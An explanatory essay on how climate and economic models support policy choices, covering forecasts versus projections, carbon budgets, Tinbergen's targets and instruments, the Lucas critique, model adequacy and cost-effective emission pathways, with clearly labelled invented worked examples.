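# Forecasting and decision support in climate modelling: what policymakers need to know to choose between pathways

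## What a climate pathway is, and the two questions a model can answer

A climate pathway is a course of greenhouse gas emissions over time, together with the changes in energy, land use and policy that produce it. On one pathway, coal plants might close by 2040 and forests might expand, while on another the plants might run for decades longer and machines might remove carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air. Governments choose between pathways whenever they set an emissions target, tax petrol or license a gas field. They often use computer models of the economy and the climate to help them choose.

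Analysts use the models for two purposes. They can feed in a set of actions and work out what would follow, or they can start from a desired outcome, such as warming of no more than 2 °C, and work out which actions would produce it. Economists drew this distinction around 1950, and it affects how much a policymaker needs to know about the future before choosing. Better choices sometimes require better forecasts. But a choice can also depend on something else, such as which groups of people would bear the harm, and then a more accurate forecast of emissions may not change it.

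### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what will probably happen. Later events can show it to be right or wrong. For example, "Global CO2 emissions will be higher in 2030 than in 2025" is a forecast, and by 2031 we will know whether it was right.

A projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. *Annex I* (2022), a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also treats projections as conditional on assumptions. A projection is not refuted if its assumptions fail, so projections are harder to check than forecasts. A projection can still be wrong if its assumptions hold but the result does not follow.

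The same calculation can serve as a projection or a forecast. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-induced warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C above its 1850–1900 level, rising by 0.27 °C per decade. That leaves 0.13 °C before warming reaches 1.5 °C, or about five years at the recent rate. The paper concludes that human-induced warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030 if emissions continue at current levels. This is a projection because it depends on an assumption about emissions. If an analyst also claims that emissions will in fact continue at current levels, it becomes a forecast with the same date, but one that also predicts how people will behave.

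A scenario is a description of a possible future based on consistent assumptions about population, incomes, technology and policy. It has no probability unless someone assigns one, and the IPCC states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A baseline is the scenario without new climate policy against which analysts compare a pathway, though the IPCC prefers the term "reference scenario" and allows it to include climate policies, such as those already in place or planned. The choice of baseline matters because most claims about what a pathway costs or saves are based on comparing it with a baseline. If a pathway brings emissions down to 20 billion tonnes in some year, it saves 40 billion tonnes against a baseline of 60 billion, but only 20 billion against a baseline of 40 billion.

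Pathways sometimes come with a probability, which can be misread. By the IPCC's definition, a 1.5 °C pathway gives roughly a one-in-two to two-in-three chance that warming stays below 1.5 °C, or returns to it by around 2100 after going over. This is the chance of that warming outcome if the world follows the pathway's emissions. The chance that the world will follow them is a separate matter, and it can be almost zero even for a pathway with a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

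### What the models contain

Most published pathways come from integrated assessment models (IAMs), which link simplified modules for the economy, energy system, land use and climate. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018), an explainer from the climate news site, describes how they are usually built. Modellers begin with assumptions, of which population and economic growth are among the most influential. The modules then pass results to one another. Rising energy demand in the economy module might push up fuel prices in the energy module, which then reduces demand. Rising food demand might require more farmland, which would mean clearing forest and raising emissions.

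Some of these equations rest on physics, but many do not. For example, no physical law determines how much people drive as they get richer, so modellers rely on economic theory and on fits to past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to behaviour in 2070.

IAMs come in two main families. A cost-benefit model chooses the climate goal itself, by weighing the cost of cutting emissions against climate damage. The best-known examples, DICE, FUND and PAGE, are simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, and they get their damage figures from a damage function, an equation that turns a level of warming into a loss of income or welfare. A cost-effectiveness model takes the goal as given and finds the cheapest way to meet it. These tend to be the large models, with detailed power plants, fuels and crops. If C is the cost of a set of actions u, T the warming that results and D the damage from that warming,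 then the two kinds of model solve:

Cost-benefit: choose u to minimise C(u) + D(T(u))

Cost-effectiveness: choose u to minimise C(u), subject to T(u) ≤ T*

The limit T* comes from outside the model, for instance from a treaty. Invented figures, in percent of world income, illustrate the difference.

| Warming limit | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 5 | 2 | 7 |
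| 2 °C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 °C | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A cost-benefit model picks 2 °C, where the total is lowest. If new research doubled all the damage figures, the totals would become 9, 10 and 18, and the model would pick 1.5 °C. A cost-effectiveness model with a limit of 2 °C would return the same pathway, at the same cost of 2, before and after the research, because it doesn't use damage figures.

This omission is common. Carbon Brief reported that, as of 2018, almost none of the complex IAM research counted the economic losses that climate change itself causes. Both families also usually add up everyone's costs before comparing them. The same total of 6 could mean that every household gives up 6 percent of its income, or that a few countries lose nearly everything and the rest lose almost nothing.

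### One equation, read in two directions

Both uses of a model fit in one line of notation:

y = f(u, z)

Here y is the outcome, u is the actions a decision-maker controls, z is everything that affects the outcome but that no one controls, and the function f is the model. A forecaster estimates y, while an analyst with a decision model sets y to the desired outcome and solves for u.

The climate offers an unusually simple f to practise on. Warming from CO2 rises almost in proportion to the total amount of CO2 that people have ever emitted. Forster and colleagues use a median estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (a gigatonne, or Gt, is a billion tonnes). Leaving other gases aside for the moment, the model is:

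added warming = 0.45 °C × (total emissions in Gt ÷ 1,000)

In the forward direction, a model calculates warming from emissions. If the world emits 40 Gt a year for 25 years, a little under the present rate, the total is 1,000 Gt, which adds 0.45 °C of warming. This result is a forecast if someone claims that emissions will actually be 40 Gt a year, and a projection otherwise.

The calculation also works backward. If governments want to limit further warming to 0.3 °C, total emissions may not exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 667 Gt. This limit is called a carbon budget. If emissions start at 40 Gt a year and fall in a straight line to zero over N years, they average 20 Gt a year, so the total is 20 × N. Setting this equal to 667 gives N of about 33 years, which means emissions must fall by 1.2 Gt every year, starting now.

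The equation does not require the straight line. The world could also emit 40 Gt a year for almost 17 years and then stop overnight, with the same 667 Gt total and the same 0.3 °C of warming. A carbon budget rules out most emissions paths but still allows infinitely many, so an analyst needs another criterion to choose among them. Cost-effectiveness models use cost. The IAM Consortium, the association of the groups that build these models, notes that modellers often use a limit on the carbon budget to represent a temperature level.

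The coefficient of 0.45 belongs to z, because nobody controls it or knows it exactly. Working backward doesn't protect against an error in it. If the true value were 0.55, then 1,000 Gt would add 0.55 °C, and the budget for 0.3 °C would shrink to 545 Gt, or 27 years of straight-line decline. If it were 0.35, the budget would grow to 857 Gt and the time to about 43 years.

Real budgets follow the same steps with a few more terms. Forster and colleagues start from a limit of 1.5 °C and subtract 1.24 °C, the average human-induced warming over 2016–2025. They also subtract 0.10 °C for future warming from pollutants other than CO2. That leaves 0.16 °C, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt allows about 360 Gt of CO2 from the middle of that decade. The world had emitted 213 Gt by the end of 2025, and they take off another 7 Gt for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. Their published figure for an even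 chance of staying within 1.5 °C is 130 Gt from the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, this budget would last a little over three years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero in just over six years.

The 0.10 °C assumes, among other things, that the world cuts methane emissions by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how such efforts go, the budget could be around 200 Gt larger or smaller, a swing that exceeds the budget itself. Whether methane belongs in u or z depends on who is making the decision. A transport ministry would put methane from cattle in z, while a government that can regulate farms would put it in u. Similarly, a single country controls only its own emissions and must place everyone else's in z.

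### Inverted problems and backcasting

The idea of solving for the actions that would meet a goal is older than climate policy. In 1949 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for a United Nations commission on employment about the prices, wages, taxes and subsidies that would keep employment at its best level. Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, was doing similar work. Tinbergen (1951), in *A Comparative Study of Two Decision Models*, credited Frisch with drawing attention to what Tinbergen called "inverted problems". Traditionally, an economist takes the tax rates as known and works out employment. In an inverted problem, politicians name the employment they want, perhaps along with a balance of payments and a standard of living, and the economist works out the tax rates. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic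 Policies*, described the general case, in which some or all of the known and unknown variables trade places.

Dekker (2021), in *Tinbergen's Theory of Economic Policymaking*, connects this change to the two men taking jobs with the state. Policy was a given in the econometric models of the 1930s, but in their new jobs the men took economic behaviour as given and treated policy as the thing to decide.

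In the full version of Frisch and Tinbergen's theory, the analyst writes down a welfare function W(y), which scores every possible outcome, and then finds the actions that achieve the highest score. Don (2004), in *How econometric models help policy makers*, recounts that Tinbergen doubted anyone could specify W in practice, since it would have to weigh the interests of different citizens against one another. He proposed a short cut in which the policymaker names a fixed target y* and the analyst solves y* = f(u, z) for u. Frisch, who had interviewed leading policymakers at length, was convinced that patient work could recover the welfare function.

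Climate modellers have inherited both sides of this disagreement. A cost-benefit IAM follows the full version, with damages and costs standing in for W. A cost-effectiveness IAM uses Tinbergen's short cut, with a temperature limit as y*. The short cut is attractive when governments cannot agree on what a flooded delta is worth. But somebody still does, out of sight, the weighing of interests that Tinbergen found so difficult when they pick the target.

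Energy analysts reached a similar method by a different route. Lovins (1976) contrasted two courses for American energy policy. The "hard path" essentially extrapolated the recent past, with ever more large power stations. The "soft path" pursued long-term goals through efficiency and renewable energy, with some fossil fuel technology during the transition. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), the Canadian researcher John Robinson built on Lovins's way of reasoning from the desired end and named it backcasting. The analyst sets policy goals, then determines how they could be met. Backcasting is looser than Tinbergen's procedure, because an analyst can work back in stages from the desired future to the present either with equations or in a workshop with a whiteboard. It also allows for bigger changes, since Tinbergen limited his 1952 method to adjusting policy settings within an existing economy,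 whereas someone backcasting an energy system may want to replace the whole system.

### Counting targets and instruments

Tinbergen is best known for the rule that, to hit any given set of independent targets, a policymaker needs at least as many independent instruments. Targets are the outcomes the policymaker wants, and instruments are the variables the policymaker controls. The rule holds because each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown, and a system with more equations than unknowns usually has no solution.

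Consider a country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year and has one instrument, a carbon price of p dollars per tonne. Suppose each dollar cuts emissions by half a million tonnes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The government wants emissions of 70 million tonnes, so:

100 − 0.5p = 70

The answer is a carbon price of $60 a tonne. But the government also has an inequality target, which is that the poorest households should lose nothing from the policy. Such a household emits 5 tonnes a year, so it would pay $300. It would pay nothing only if the price were zero, so no carbon price can meet both targets, however good the model is.

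The government can remove the difficulty with a second instrument, a rebate of R dollars to every household. The poor household then breaks even when R = 5p, so a price of $60 requires a rebate of $300. A rich household that emits 15 tonnes pays $900 and gets $300 back, a net loss of $600, so the gap between the two households narrows.

The ministry in charge of emissions cannot set the price without knowing what rebate the ministry in charge of incomes plans, because the rebate can affect emissions as well as inequality. Suppose people spend part of the rebate on fuel, so that every $100 of it adds a million tonnes of emissions. The first equation then becomes 100 − 0.5p + 0.01R = 70, and solving the two equations together gives a price of about $67 and a rebate of about $333.

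The rule requires the instruments to be independent. If the law fixes the rebate at $2 for every $1 of carbon price, the government really has only one instrument, and at a carbon price of $60 the poor household is down $180. The same problem arises if the second instrument is a permit scheme that raises the price of the same fuels as the tax. As Don points out, having enough instruments is necessary for a solution but not sufficient, because they must also affect the targets in different ways. In his Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models*, Tinbergen (1969) named tax and education policies as the main instruments for addressing inequality, and most of those have little to do with the price of coal.

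A government can also have more instruments than targets. Tinbergen called such a policy indeterminate and recommended specifying the target more exactly. The 667 Gt budget, for example, is one target with a separate emissions figure to choose for every year. A cost-effectiveness model selects the cheapest solution. A government might instead use the freedom to pursue another target, such as protecting coal regions from sudden collapse.

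### The prediction inside a decision model

A decision model still depends on prediction. Solving for 667 Gt is useful only if emitting 667 Gt really would add about 0.3 °C, and that is a conditional prediction of the form "if u, then y". Don describes a division of labour in which the policymaker chooses the values of the instruments and the expert then forecasts what will happen to the targets.

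People often answer the backward question by asking the forward one repeatedly. Don reports that in Dutch practice, officials propose a package of measures, experts run it through the model and report back, and the officials revise the package. The same method works for the carbon example, using only ordinary projections. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line over 50 years, they total 1,000 Gt and cause 0.45 °C of warming, which exceeds the 0.3 °C limit. A 30-year fall gives 600 Gt and 0.27 °C, which is comfortably within the limit. A 33-year fall gives 660 Gt and just under 0.3 °C.

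So the difference lies in what the analyst is asked for. In the discussions printed as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, in which Frisch took part, the statistician Herman Wold asked how a decision model differs from a forecasting model. He began his answer by noting that political actions rest on value judgements. Unlike a forecast, a decision model requires someone to specify the desired outcome, which cannot be derived from data.

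The second difference matters more for climate policy. To forecast warming, an analyst must estimate what people will emit, which means guessing at elections, inventions and wars. Finding the budget for 0.3 °C required no such estimate, because emissions were what was being chosen. A decision model needs f and some view of z, but not a forecast of u. How much this helps depends on how much of the world the decision-maker controls. It helps considerably when all governments act together, but much less when New Zealand acts alone, because nearly all emissions are outside its control and so belong in z.

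The function f has to meet a stricter standard in a decision model than in a forecast. A forecaster can use any reliable regularity. Tinbergen recalled that the Central Planning Bureau, after some years of trying to explain investment with equations, found it safer to ask industrialists what they planned to invest. That is a sensible way to forecast, but the replies do not show what the same industrialists would do under a different tax. To work that out, the analyst needs what Frisch called autonomous relations, which stay the same when other parts of the system change. Don notes that many equations about behaviour are not autonomous when the policies under consideration include changes to institutions. Climate pathways include many such changes. For example, an equation that links driving to fuel prices, fitted to decades when almost every car burned petrol, may forecast next year's emissions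 very well but be of little use for assessing a pathway that replaces those cars.

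## Deciding which kind of question is being asked

An equation that forecasts well can be a poor guide to policy, so an analyst has to work out what kind of question the decision depends on before picking a model.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two people making decisions about rain. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, which requires knowing how likely rain is. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

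If, for illustration, carrying an umbrella is a $1 nuisance and a soaking costs $5, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Any reliable forecast is enough for that decision, even one based on the behaviour of cows, because it doesn't matter why it rains. If a rain dance costs $1,000 and rain would save a crop worth $10,000, the dance pays only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 10 percentage points. A reliable forecast of a 30 percent chance without the dance isn't enough, because the farmer also needs to know the chance with it.

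Kleinberg and colleagues put this in a formula. With u for the action and y for the outcome, as before, and π for the payoff, a small change in the action has two effects:

dπ/du = ∂π/∂u + (∂π/∂y × ∂y/∂u)

The first term is the action's effect on the payoff with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella gains its owner $4 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't, so the owner has to predict y, whether it will rain. The second term is how much the outcome matters, multiplied by how much the action changes it. This term is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect the weather. For the rain dance, the first term is only a fee, which is the same whether or not it rains, so the question is entirely about whether dancing causes rain.

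Pure prediction problems may be rarer than the toy examples suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement, which is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They trained a machine-learning model on the records of older Americans to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

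Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object that the model predicts who will die but not who would benefit most. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly answered this objection by finding that signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. But that finding leaves open what risk an individual patient would accept, and whether avoiding one futile operation justifies postponing nearly four useful ones. Someone has to decide how much each outcome matters, and to whom, before a forecast can settle the choice.

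### Classifying a decision in four steps

1. Name who decides, and what they control.
2. List the options that are really open to them.
3. Ask whether choosing one option over another would change the outcome being predicted.
4. Ask what difference between the options would settle the choice.

It is easy to skip the first step, which is deciding what kind of question is being asked. Parson (1995), in *Integrated assessment and environmental policy making*, observed that most climate assessments of the time implicitly addressed a single national or global decision-maker who could weigh the cost of cutting emissions against everything else. Parson doubted that such a decision-maker existed. A small country that has to look after its harbours and farms needs estimates of impacts by sector, place, group and time. A cost-effectiveness model suits governments that have already agreed on a target.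 A model that treats Europe as one region is of little use to officials who must divide a target among its member states.

Listing the options narrows the question. Suppose a city is choosing between a 1-metre sea wall and a 2-metre wall that costs $80 million more, and a flood over the lower wall would do $400 million of damage. The city needs to know whether the chance of such a flood is above or below 20 percent. That is a narrower question than "How far will the sea rise?", which forecasters could keep refining indefinitely.

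The third step is to determine whether the decision-maker can influence the outcome being forecast or only prepare for it. The answer can depend on who decides. A city can only prepare for the sea level in 2150, but all the world's governments acting together can partly influence it.

The two households from the earlier carbon-tax example, which pay $300 and $900 a year, illustrate the fourth step. If the country has equal numbers of each, returning the money in equal payments of $600 leaves the poor household $300 better off and the rich one $300 worse off. An income-tax cut might instead return $100 to the poor household and $1,100 to the rich one, leaving the poor household $200 worse off. National emissions could be nearly identical in the two cases. The finance minister is choosing who gets the money, and a more accurate emissions forecast would help little with that choice.

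Here are the four steps applied to five decisions. The last of them concerns a fund that pays developing countries for climate harm.

| Decision | Who decides | Options | Does the choice change the predicted outcome? | What would settle it | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a sea wall | City or coastal authority | 1 m or 2 m | No, the wall does not move the sea | The chance of water above 1 m | Mostly prediction |
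| National carbon budget | Government or parliament | A larger or smaller share of the global budget | National emissions yes, global warming only slightly | What share is fair, and what it would cost | Value judgement, then causation |
| Year of net zero | Government or parliament | An earlier or later date | Yes, if the law has any effect | Total emissions up to that date, and whether policies can deliver it | Mostly causation |
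| Return of carbon-tax revenue | Finance ministry | Equal payments or a tax cut | Slightly, through what people buy | Who gains and who loses | Mostly distribution |
| Rules of a loss-and-damage fund | The fund's board and its member governments | Pay by size of loss, or put the poorest first | Not the storm, but possibly the recovery | Who suffers which harms, and whose claims come first | Distribution and value judgement |

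The labels are approximate. Even the question about the sea wall, which looks like the purest umbrella of the five, is partly causal if the wall encourages people to build houses behind it, because the wall then changes the damage a flood would do. The fund's board also needs a forecast to know how much money to raise.

The two middle decisions in a country's climate law, its budget and its net-zero date, are also connected. Take a country with 1 percent of the world's people and 2 percent of its emissions, and the global budget of 667 Gt worked out earlier. A share based on population gives the country 6.7 Gt, while a share based on current emissions gives it 13.3 Gt. If it emits 0.8 Gt a year now and cuts in a straight line to net zero, it has about 17 years to get there under the first share and about 33 under the second. So a parliament debating the date may be arguing about which fairness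 principle to adopt without discussing it openly, and its members could not settle that choice with a forecast of the country's emissions.

### Judging a model by its job

Once the analyst knows the question, asking which model is most accurate may be the wrong next step. In the invented example below, with figures in millions of tonnes, policy B would cut emissions more than policy A.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Average error |
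|---|---|---|---|
| What would really happen | 80 | 70 | |
| First model | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Second model | 76 | 77 | 5.5 |

The second model's estimates are closer to the true values, but they would lead a minister to choose the wrong policy. The first model's estimates are 10 million tonnes too high for both policies, so the errors cancel when the minister compares the policies. But a government that used either model to check policy B against a legal limit of 75 million tonnes would reject it, although B would comply.

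The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should ultimately ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a storm-surge model for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. If the purpose is to predict whether the water at given places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours, the model is adequate when forecasters using their usual methods in normal conditions nearly always get that right.

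Whether a model is adequate depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how accurately it represents its target, so the same model can be adequate for one user and inadequate for another. Parker cites a model of the Rhine delta whose builders wanted to rank water policies through to the end of the century. It had to represent floods and droughts accurately enough, but it also had to run fast because the planners had many policies to explore within a five-year programme. A slower model could therefore have been worse for them even if it was more accurate.

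How to test a model also depends on the question. An evaluator can check a model's accuracy one part at a time, but this doesn't settle whether the model is useful for a decision, because a large error in one part may do no harm if another part reliably offsets it. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, compare models to subway maps. Passengers don't mind that the distances are wrong, but they would mind if the map showed two separate stations as one dot.

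One objection is that this standard is too demanding to use. Nobody can wait until 2100 to see whether a climate model got the warming right, and good performance on the past may not carry over to a hotter world. The philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed that evaluators ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that a model can be adequate for it but not for precise prediction. If evaluators cannot establish adequacy for any purpose of interest, that reflects the limits of current knowledge rather than a flaw in the standard.

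I think most evaluators could accept the reply, but it moves a cost onto the person deciding.

If a city knows only that a 2-metre flood is possible, it cannot tell whether the chance of one is above or below 20 percent, so it has to decide about the wall by some other rule.

The test gives mixed results for integrated assessment models. Schaumann (2023), in *What to expect of integrated assessment models*, finds the cost-benefit model DICE useful for seeing what different assumptions lead to, but not for quantitative guidance. REMIND, a larger model, can assess pathways that are possible in theory, but users should not expect accurate forecasts from it. Schaumann proposes lowering expectations and having modellers state what their results can support.

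### Three questions about the future

Scenarios need the same sorting as models. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) classifies them by what the user wants to know and divides each class in two.

- **Predictive** scenarios answer "What will happen?" They include forecasts, and what-if scenarios, which trace the results of a specified event such as a new tax.
- **Explorative** scenarios answer "What can happen?" External scenarios vary things the user cannot control, such as the oil price, while strategic scenarios vary the user's own actions.
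- **Normative** scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?" Preserving scenarios reach it by adjusting the present system, and transforming scenarios by changing the system's structure.

A what-if scenario is the same thing as a projection. Tinbergen's method falls under preserving scenarios, and most backcasting falls under transforming ones. The city with the sea wall would want a forecast, or a set of external scenarios if nobody can supply credible probabilities. A parliament setting a net-zero date would want a normative scenario to find a route, then what-if scenarios to check whether the policies along it would work.

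Börjeson and colleagues note that a single study can contain several types of scenario, which is reasonable as long as readers can tell which type they are looking at.

### The dispute over IIASA's energy scenarios

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, published *Energy in a Finite World*, the result of a seven-year study. The study was best known for two scenarios, High and Low, for the world's energy supply and demand up to 2030. It also made urgent policy recommendations.

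Keepin (1984), in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, found that several of the main results were already in the input data and passed through the computer models unchanged. Keepin also disputed the claim that the results were robust, calculating that for North America, making nuclear power 16 percent more expensive and raising the limit on coal extraction by 7 percent would remove nuclear electricity from the Low scenario entirely by 2030. A companion article by Wynne (1984), *The institutional context of science, models, and policy*, found two contradictory images of scientific authority in the IIASA programme's statements.

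Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, replied with a colleague in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984). They reran the model with Keepin's changes and agreed that coal gained ground, but contested Keepin's result. Their larger complaint was that Keepin had mistaken the purpose of the models, which was to keep the figures consistent across several conceivable futures, not to forecast the actual one. If so, it is not a serious fault that the outputs closely followed the inputs, because the models were doing something like bookkeeping.

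Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, later described the purpose differently. In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992), he wrote that the designers meant the scenarios to be descriptive, and intended a 50 percent probability that actual energy demand would fall between High and Low. That is a forecast, and he checked it against actual figures up to 1990 and a 1992 poll of energy projections for later years. The Low scenario did well on total energy, with a 2020 figure equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of oil, against 12.7 billion from the poll's medians. But its figure for nuclear energy in 2020 was at least three times the poll's median. In Parker's terms, the scenario might have been adequate for judging how much energy the world would use but badly inadequate for deciding how many reactors to build.

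IIASA reprinted the article in 1993 with a foreword by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who led its work on energy and the environment. He attributed much of the controversy to modellers and critics not sufficiently separating the normative aspects of the scenarios from the descriptive ones. For example, the scenarios' growth in nuclear power could be tested as a description against the number of reactors that utilities ordered, but defending it as a recommendation required explaining why the world should want those reactors rather than something else the money could buy.

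The diagnosis persuasively explains why the two sides misunderstood each other, though it came from the institute under criticism. But it does not rebut Keepin's second finding. If a modest change in costs really could remove nuclear power from the results, the case for building it was fragile, whatever the scenarios were called.

Schrattenholzer's rule was to judge descriptive scenarios by how far they miss what happens, and normative ones by their goals. A rival study by Goldemberg and colleagues put world energy use in 2020 at the equivalent of 7.9 billion tonnes of oil. The world had already passed that level by 1990, so the study looked hopeless as a forecast. Schrattenholzer treated it as a blueprint for a more attractive energy system, for which plausibility had never been the aim, but added that the widening gap between the scenario and actual energy use was still evidence about the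 chances of carrying it out.

### When a good forecasting equation gives bad advice

The opposite mistake is to take an equation that forecasts well and use it to choose a policy. In the classic warning against this, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to whether it can evaluate policies.

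Lucas was attacking the framework that economists had taken from Tinbergen. In simplified form, it describes the economy by an equation such as

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ)

where θ stands for numbers that the analyst estimates from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare policies, the analyst changes the policy and leaves θ alone. But θ summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. When the policy changes, their expectations change, and θ may change with them.

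Lucas was mainly arguing against the belief that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions in past data, but once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation shifts. Lucas also noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and kept refitting their equations, habits that make more sense if the parameters θ drift than if they are fixed.

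In the carbon-tax example, this error could make the ministry miss its target. Earlier, every $100 of rebate added a million tonnes of emissions, which gave a carbon price of about $67 and a rebate of about $333. Suppose the ministry had estimated that effect from occasional one-off payments, most of which households saved. Households will spend more of a rebate they can count on every year. If the true effect is three million tonnes per $100, the ministry's policy brings emissions down to only about 77 million tonnes, not the target of 70. Hitting the target while protecting the poor household would take a price of about $86 and a rebate of about $429. The original equation might still have forecast well as long as the payments stayed occasional.

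Lucas concluded that policy simulations with the major models of the day could, in principle, provide no useful information about the actual consequences of a policy. How far this applies to climate models depends on which part of the model is being used. Announcing a policy does not change how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so the figure of 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt is not open to this criticism, whatever its other uncertainties. The equations for investment, driving and household spending are. For those, a few years of data from a place that already pays a permanent rebate may be more useful to the ministry than decades of data from a place without one.

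## Working backwards from a temperature goal to actions

Cost-effectiveness models work back from a limit on warming to choices about power plants, fuels and crops over most of a century. They solve for a carbon price much as the ministry did in the carbon-tax example, but on a far larger scale. The results guide treaties and national targets, and campaigners in the Netherlands have tried to make one of them binding on an oil company. How far the results can be relied on depends on how the models produce them.

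### From a temperature limit to a carbon price

Modellers first replace the temperature limit with something easier to compute. Few of these models calculate warming while they search for a solution, according to *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals* (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022), a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). Modellers usually impose a carbon budget, or test different carbon prices until one produces the intended total emissions. A separate, simplified climate model then estimates how much warming those emissions would cause.

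Next, the model finds the cheapest cuts that keep emissions within the budget. Let b be baseline emissions in a given year, a the cut, C(a) its cost, B the budget, r the discount rate and t the number of years from now:

choose the cuts a to minimise the sum over all years of C(a) ÷ (1 + r)^t, subject to the sum over all years of (b − a) ≤ B

The discount rate makes later costs count for less. At 5 percent a year, a cost of $100 thirty years from now counts as about $23 today.

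The solution includes a carbon price, which is the amount by which the total cost would rise if the budget were one tonne smaller. In the cheapest solution, every sector and region has the same marginal cost, which is the cost of the last tonne it cuts. If the last tonne cost $50 in steelmaking and $90 in aviation, moving a tonne of cuts from aviation to steel would save $40. The same logic applies between years, except that discounting makes later cuts look cheaper, so in the simplest models the carbon price rises every year at the discount rate.

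Dietz, Setzer and colleagues (2025), in *Translating climate science into legal standards*, describe this price as the one that would give companies and consumers the incentive to cut emissions to the required level. Governments don't have to charge it, because they could also get the cuts through regulations or subsidies. In the pathways that Riahi and colleagues assess, the price in 2030 is about $90 a tonne for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, and about $220 for 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. These figures measure how demanding each goal is within the models and are not recommended tax rates.

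### How discounting postpones the cuts

An invented example with two dates shows what the discount rate does. Without cuts, the world would emit 6 units now and 6 in thirty years. The budget for the two dates together is 3 units, so the world must cut 9. At either date, the marginal cost of cutting q units is 10q.

| Discount rate | Emissions now | Emissions in 30 years | Carbon price now | Carbon price in 30 years |
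|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 32 | 58 |
| 5% | 4.3 | −1.3 | 17 | 73 |

All three rows meet the same budget. At 5 percent, the world emits 4.3 units at the first date, which is more than the whole budget, and then has to remove 1.3 units from the air. The world is in overshoot between the two dates. Most of the people who decided to wait will have retired by the time the removal is due. If removal technology never becomes available and emissions only fall to zero, the total stays at 4.3 units, 44 percent over budget.

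Riahi and colleagues report the same pattern in the full-sized models, where lower discount rates bring cuts forward and reduce both overshoot and reliance on carbon removal. Modellers can also forbid overshoot, as many recent studies do. If the running total in the example may never exceed 3 units, the cheapest solution at a 5 percent discount rate is to emit 3 units now and none later, which raises the discounted cost by 14 percent. Whether avoiding overshoot is worth the extra cost depends on how much one trusts the removal machines and how much harm the overshoot would do, and the cost figures include neither of these.

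The timing also depends on how much foresight the modellers assume. Some models solve for the whole century at once, as if investors in 2026 knew the carbon price in 2080. Others, called recursive-dynamic models, solve one period at a time. In a whole-century model, investors will not build a gas plant designed to run for forty years if a rising carbon price would force it to close after fifteen. In a period-by-period model, they may build the plant because it pays at today's price, and then have to write it off. Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, notes that period-by-period models tend to give higher total costs when they also include market imperfections. Real investors know less about the future than whole-century models assume and usually more than period-by-period models assume, so neither type of model gives a forecast of what the transition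 will cost.

### Who cuts and who pays

The cheapest solution also determines where emissions are cut. Suppose a poor region with an income of 2,000 and a rich region with an income of 10,000 each emit 10 units, and together they must cut 9. The marginal cost of cutting q units is 10q in the poor region and 20q in the rich one, perhaps because the poor region still has old coal plants that are cheap to replace.

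The total cost is lowest when both regions have the same marginal cost, so 10 times the poor region's cut must equal 20 times the rich region's. With 9 units to cut, that means 6 in the poor region and 3 in the rich one, at a carbon price of 60. Adding up the marginal costs from zero gives a cost of 5 × 6² = 180 for the poor region and 10 × 3² = 90 for the rich one. Cutting 9.1 units instead of 9 would raise the combined cost from 270 to about 276, or roughly 60 per extra unit, which matches the carbon price.

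| | Poor region cuts | Rich region cuts | Poor region pays | Rich region pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest split | 6 | 3 | 180 (9% of income) | 90 (0.9%) | 270 |
| Equal split | 4.5 | 4.5 | 101.25 (5.1%) | 202.50 (2.0%) | 303.75 |
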